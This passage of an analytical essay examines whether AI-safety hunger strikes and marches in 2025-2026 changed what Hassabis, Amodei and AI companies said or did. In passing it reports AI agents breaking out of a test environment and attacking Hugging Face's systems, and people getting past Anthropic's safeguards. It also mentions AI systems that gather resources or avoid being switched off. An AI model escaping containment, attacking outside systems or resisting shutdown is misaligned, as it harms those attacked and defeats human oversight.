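Free people have also fasted against companies. Beautiful Trouble mentions religious leaders who went on hunger strike to support Florida farmworkers and their boycott of Taco Bell. The boycott could drive away customers, and combining it with a fast fits the handbook's advice that a hunger strike works best alongside other tactics. The men outside Anthropic and DeepMind had no boycott or union behind them.

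One commenter on both forums had reviewed the research on large nonviolent protests and was about 90 percent confident that they work, but "very uncertain" whether that research applied much to hunger strikes. That uncertainty is reasonable, because a march of 100,000 people shows politicians how many voters care about an issue, while a hunger strike by three people shows how much those three care. The commenter argued more narrowly that people tend to be too sure that protests fail, and should be less confident that this one would. The comment had seven votes of agreement and none against on the Effective Altruism Forum, so readers there may have been less hostile to the fasts than the loudest critics were.

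### What would have changed their minds

Samin said he would "somewhat" change his mind if any of the coverage went viral in the United States with a good message. A popular story that made the strikers look mad wouldn't count, which was consistent with his complaint about attention. But he didn't say how many readers a story would need to count as viral, or who would judge its message. He also offered to bet that a reply from Hassabis wouldn't make Amodei look particularly villainous for staying silent.

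Trazzi said it was too early to judge and offered to look back with Samin at the end of the year. Samin agreed and suggested that Trazzi post some predictions first. Predictions would have made the review much more useful, since supporters of almost any protest can point to something good that happened afterwards. Another reader scheduled an email to himself for 20 December so he could remind them both.

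A few months later, Trazzi wrote in the post introducing his documentary about the strike that the film was the best follow-up he could give Samin. The film presents one faster's case for the strike, but Samin had asked for evidence that the message had reached people who didn't already agree with the strikers.

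## Whether the fasts changed what companies said or did

### Sympathy from employees

The London strikers got more of a response from DeepMind's employees than from its management, which had only given the press a general statement. Trazzi had described conversations with David Silver and others, and when he released his documentary he wrote that the protest had "received internal support from employees at DeepMind".

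All of this rests on Trazzi's word, and it shows sympathy at most. No DeepMind employee is known to have resigned, turned down work or taken the demand to Hassabis because of the fast. The people who stopped to talk to him were also likely to be the friendlier ones, since those who thought he was wasting his time could walk past. Elliot Callender, who began a fast outside Anthropic in November 2026, also said that several Anthropic employees had responded well to his appeal, according to InternetUA's *Активіст третій день голодує біля Anthropic, вимагаючи попередити про ризики ШІ* (2026), a second-hand report in Ukrainian.

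Employees did organise in 2026, though for something milder. In July more than 1,100 people at AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, in which they asked Washington to back an international effort to build the tools for slowing AI development. They worried about AI systems that design their own successors faster than anyone can understand or control, which is close to what Trazzi had said he feared. But they didn't ask any company to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, had talked to many of the signatories and told Fortune (2026) that "they don't want a pause". The letter is good evidence that many staff shared the strikers' fear, though not that they got it from the strikers.

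### Hassabis's answer at Davos

The nearest thing to a success came in January 2026, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked Hassabis whether he would advocate pausing the development of bigger models, to let regulation and society catch up, if all the other big AI companies were willing to pause too. "I think so," he said. The blog post *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026) reproduces the exchange from a newsletter by the journalist Robert Wright. Hassabis said he had always dreamed of scientists working together on the last steps to AGI in an international body like CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. He added that a pause by one company, one country or even the whole West would be "no use unless the whole world agrees", at least on minimum standards.

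This was less than Trazzi and Sheremet had asked for. Chang asked only whether Hassabis would advocate a pause, which a chief executive can do without committing his company to one. His condition was also harder to meet than theirs, because it covered the whole world and not just the major companies. Still, he publicly accepted the principle, which he had not done during their hunger strike.

Stop The AI Race, the campaign that grew out of the London fast, at first described Hassabis's position accurately. In its announcement of the March 2026 march, it wrote that he had said "he would be open to it", with international coordination as a bottleneck. Trazzi put it more strongly in a report to his funders on Manifund, a website where people finance charitable projects, writing that Hassabis "said he would pause if everyone else also pauses". Hassabis had not quite made that commitment, though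 it was the one Trazzi wanted.

Wright was unimpressed. He noted that AI safety advocates had applauded Hassabis online for saying something that was "a pretty easy thing to say", since nobody expected all the other companies to agree any time soon. Samin had made much the same objection to the demand itself. An easy statement is also weaker evidence that the fasts influenced Hassabis, because he could more readily have made it without outside pressure.

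### Did the documentary help?

Trazzi thinks his 22-minute documentary, released on 8 January, had something to do with what Hassabis told Chang about two weeks later. In the same report to his funders, he called this the film's main impact. He wrote that friends at DeepMind had sent him many comments, "which I assume means the video was watched internally and pressured Demis". He also said the film might have led somebody to arrange for Hassabis to be asked the question.

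The film cost about $13,500 to make. By Trazzi's count it had 87,000 views, 900 likes and 2,600 hours of watch time. That is less than two minutes per view, so most viewers can't have seen much of the argument. This would matter less if the film had reached the right people at DeepMind. Trazzi's friends there had evidently seen it, but they had a personal reason to watch, so their viewing is weak evidence that it had spread through the company.

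Hassabis had also long been saying similar things. In February 2025, seven months before the fasts, he told Axios that rules for AI had to be international, because otherwise nations would compete, and that a race made the technology harder to keep safe (*Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards*). At Davos he told Chang that he was already "on record" about what he would like to see.

He also raised the subject without Chang's prompting. In a separate session with Amodei, Zanny Minton Beddoes, the editor of The Economist, asked him about the risk of a popular backlash against AI. According to the World Economic Forum's transcript, he turned to competition between the United States and China, then suggested that "a slightly slower pace" might be good if countries could coordinate. Nobody had gone on hunger strike outside JPMorgan Chase, but Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The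 world's too busy to help* reported that the bank's head, Jamie Dimon, suggested the same week that the rollout of AI might have to slow down to prevent civil unrest.

So the documentary probably doesn't explain Hassabis's answer. It's a bit more plausible that the protest helped prompt Chang's question, because her hypothetical closely resembled Trazzi's condition, which several newspapers had reported because of the fast. But the question is also an obvious one to ask someone who says he would like to go slower and can't do it alone. Chang could settle this by saying where she got the question.

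Hassabis went further in July 2026. According to Semafor, he called for a US standards body that would receive new models 30 days before launch, and said that frontier companies could coordinate a slowdown if major risks came to light. His proposal included some of the mechanisms that the one-sentence demand of 2025 lacked. It also made a slowdown depend on the discovery of a danger, whereas Trazzi wanted companies to stop once they had all agreed to. Semafor linked the proposal to "Plan A", in which AI researchers set out a path to international collaboration and a coordinated delay.

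### Amodei's change of position

Amodei, who had never answered Reichstadter's letter, seemed at Davos to agree with much of it. He expected AI to overtake people sooner than Hassabis did and said he wished he had Hassabis's timeline of five to ten years. Minton Beddoes told him, "Well, you could just slow down," which was roughly what Reichstadter had been saying during his hunger strike. Amodei replied that he couldn't, because of geopolitical adversaries, and that an agreement to slow down would be very hard to enforce. If the United States stopped selling advanced chips to China, he said, the contest would be between him and Hassabis, and he was "very confident" that they could work that out.

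This answers Reichstadter's demand for a unilateral halt, but not the demand for a conditional pause. Amodei could have promised a conditional pause while explaining that he doubted China would ever meet the condition.

By early July 2026, Anthropic had come closer to making the commitment the strikers sought in 2025 than Hassabis had at Davos. In a post quoted by Sloan, the Anthropic Institute, which is part of the company, supported having the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development. It promised to work on ways for companies to check that others had really stopped. If such systems existed, it wrote, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", provided that other developers near the frontier verifiably did so too. The post addressed cheating, which the strikers' demand didn't, but it stated only an expectation, and Trazzi didn't accept that as a commitment.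 His campaign had taken the demand to Anthropic by then, so the post could have been a response to it, but the passage Sloan quotes doesn't mention the campaign.

Two months later, in September, Amodei called for a slowdown himself. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that "over the last few months" he had become convinced that investing in safety was no longer enough and that companies must slow the pace at which they improve their models. His two reasons, as Millar (2026) summarises them in *We Have Failed Our First Collective AI Safety Challenge*, were that AI could outrun people's ability to understand and control it, and that existing systems were already misaligned enough to cause catastrophic damage but not yet capable enough to do it. Elon Musk and Sam Altman endorsed the call.

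Neither reason involves protesters, and Millar lists several much more recent events that could have alarmed Amodei. In July OpenAI admitted that its AI agents had broken out of a test environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. On 8 September a researcher resigned from Anthropic over the industry's attitude to safety, and other researchers publicly echoed the complaint. Two days later Anthropic reported that people had repeatedly got past its safeguards to attempt cyberattacks and weapons development. Amodei published his essay that weekend. A fast that had ended almost a year earlier is much less likely to explain the essay than these events are.

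On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) made a more concrete announcement, proposing principles for legislation and listing steps that Anthropic had taken on its own. The company had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which he says that the time would go mainly into alignment and protecting the model from theft. He calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and says that no safety incident prompted the decision. One commenter on that post pointed out that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from improving its models to safety work.

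This resembles Reichstadter's demand more than Trazzi's. Anthropic held back a frontier model without waiting for anyone else to do the same, although Amodei had said in January that it couldn't. But it held back only one training run for a few weeks, whereas Reichstadter wanted it to stop for good. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group that studies how AI may develop, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

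Amodei still considered stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not build it first, because its benefits are great, and because he believed it could be built safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, a response from the AI Futures Project, welcomed the essay but disagreed about pausing. Lifland wanted AI research and development to pause as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States was serious about negotiating. He thought making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China.

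Reichstadter's fallback demand was for an explanation, and the essay does give one of a sort. Amodei recalls asking himself whether he should work on AI at all, and says he decided that the size of the risk depends on the choices of the people who build AI. That is a reason for careful people to build it, but it doesn't answer Reichstadter's question about their right to put other people in danger.

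Neither Amodei nor his colleagues are known to have attributed the essays, the delay or the change of position to the hunger strikes. Reichstadter can fairly claim to have asked for a slowdown a year before Amodei did, but that does not show that he persuaded Amodei.

### The marches

The link between the fasts and the marches of 2026 is much firmer, because Trazzi organised the marches. The announcement for the first march begins with the September 2025 request to Hassabis, says that "public pressure works", and extends the same demand to Altman, Musk and Amodei. On 21 March the protesters marched from Anthropic to OpenAI and xAI, Musk's company. Reichstadter was among them, according to Futurism, although his own demand had been unconditional.

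Campbell reported "dozens" of protesters outside Anthropic, while Trazzi called it the biggest AI safety protest in American history. Both may be right, since earlier protests had been tiny. On 11 July a second march went from OpenAI to Anthropic. The organisers had expected about 200 people from 13 groups, and Sloan, who joined the march, put the crowd in the "low hundreds". He also reported a marching band and a "goofy and polite" mood, much lighter than at the London fast, where a man fainted outside an office.

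The marches were small for a city the size of San Francisco, but they could draw supporters that the fasts couldn't. Scott Alexander expected about half of the July marchers to come from groups that mainly oppose data centres. If he was right, the demand was reaching people who didn't start out worried about extinction. They could support it by marching on a Saturday afternoon, and few of them would have gone on hunger strike.

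Despite the marches, by December there was no sign that Altman, Musk or Amodei had made the commitment in the form the campaign wanted, though all three had spoken in favour of slowing down. After Amodei's September essay, the campaign called another march, this time to City Hall, to ask the mayor and the board of supervisors to declare an emergency and enforce a pause within San Francisco. Trazzi had started asking a government to act, although a city can do little about a race between companies that could train their models elsewhere.

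### The fasts of 2026

Reichstadter also turned to the city, fasting again in September 2026 at San Francisco City Hall. He had already spent 30 days outside Anthropic without an answer, and elected officials, unlike the company, have to face voters.

Almost 14 months passed after the end of his first fast before another hunger striker drew similar attention outside Anthropic. Callender, who was 22, started on 23 November 2026, when feelings about the company were already strong. Earlier that month, Anthropic had disclosed that it had passed its own threshold for AI-accelerated progress. In *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day*, Pho (2026) reported for the local news site Mission Local that police arrested demonstrators at the company's headquarters on 19 November, the day its shares began trading.

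Callender wanted Anthropic to stop working on recursive self-improvement, or RSI, in which AI systems improve themselves and each version gets better at making the next. His sign read "Stop doing Really Stupid Idea". He listed eight conditions, and TechSpot's *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day* (2026) explains that any one of them would end the fast. Three were very large:

- Anthropic halts all AI research, development and training, and puts at least 80 percent of its cash and revenue into lobbying for a treaty between two countries.
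- Governments ratify a treaty that halts AI research, development and training.
- California or the federal government uses executive powers to halt recursive self-improvement within its borders.

Anthropic could easily meet a fourth demand by itself, which is to put a notice headed "AI might kill everyone" on all its products. The notice would explain why AI systems with very different goals might all find it useful to gather resources or avoid being switched off, say how long researchers have discussed extinction, and describe the Hugging Face attack. TechSpot observed that Anthropic had already warned investors of much the same danger in its share prospectus.

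This condition addresses Samin's complaint about publicity better than anything in 2025 did, because meeting it means telling the public why scientists are worried. But a company is unlikely to print that heading on a product it is trying to sell. If Anthropic did, Callender planned to take the same demand to OpenAI next, so giving in would have brought the industry little relief from protest.

Callender's remaining conditions let him stop without winning. He would leave if his health fell below limits he had set, if civil infrastructure collapsed for more than 72 hours, if somebody produced a credible new theory of how agents make decisions, or if he found a better use for his time, such as research on improving human cognition. Reichstadter had not publicly set any such limits. These conditions make Callender's fast safer but also easier to wait out, a trade-off people had argued over in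 2025.

TechSpot reports that Sky Parker joined Callender for a planned four-day fast, and Davis describes several others sitting with him at a table of empty plates on Thanksgiving. Anthropic didn't immediately reply when Davis asked about the protest. Both articles mention Reichstadter's fast, but it isn't clear that Callender got the idea from him. Callender had demonstrated outside Anthropic and OpenAI earlier in the year and may have thought of fasting independently.

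Trazzi had hoped that imitators would put the same question to several chief executives at once, and the marches came closer to doing this than the fasts did. Most people who feared the same outcome as Callender chose less drastic action. *From hunger strikes to human barricades* (Pho, 2026) describes a gap between AI safety advocates' urgency and their openness to drastic measures. The article came out on 2 December, Callender's tenth day without food.
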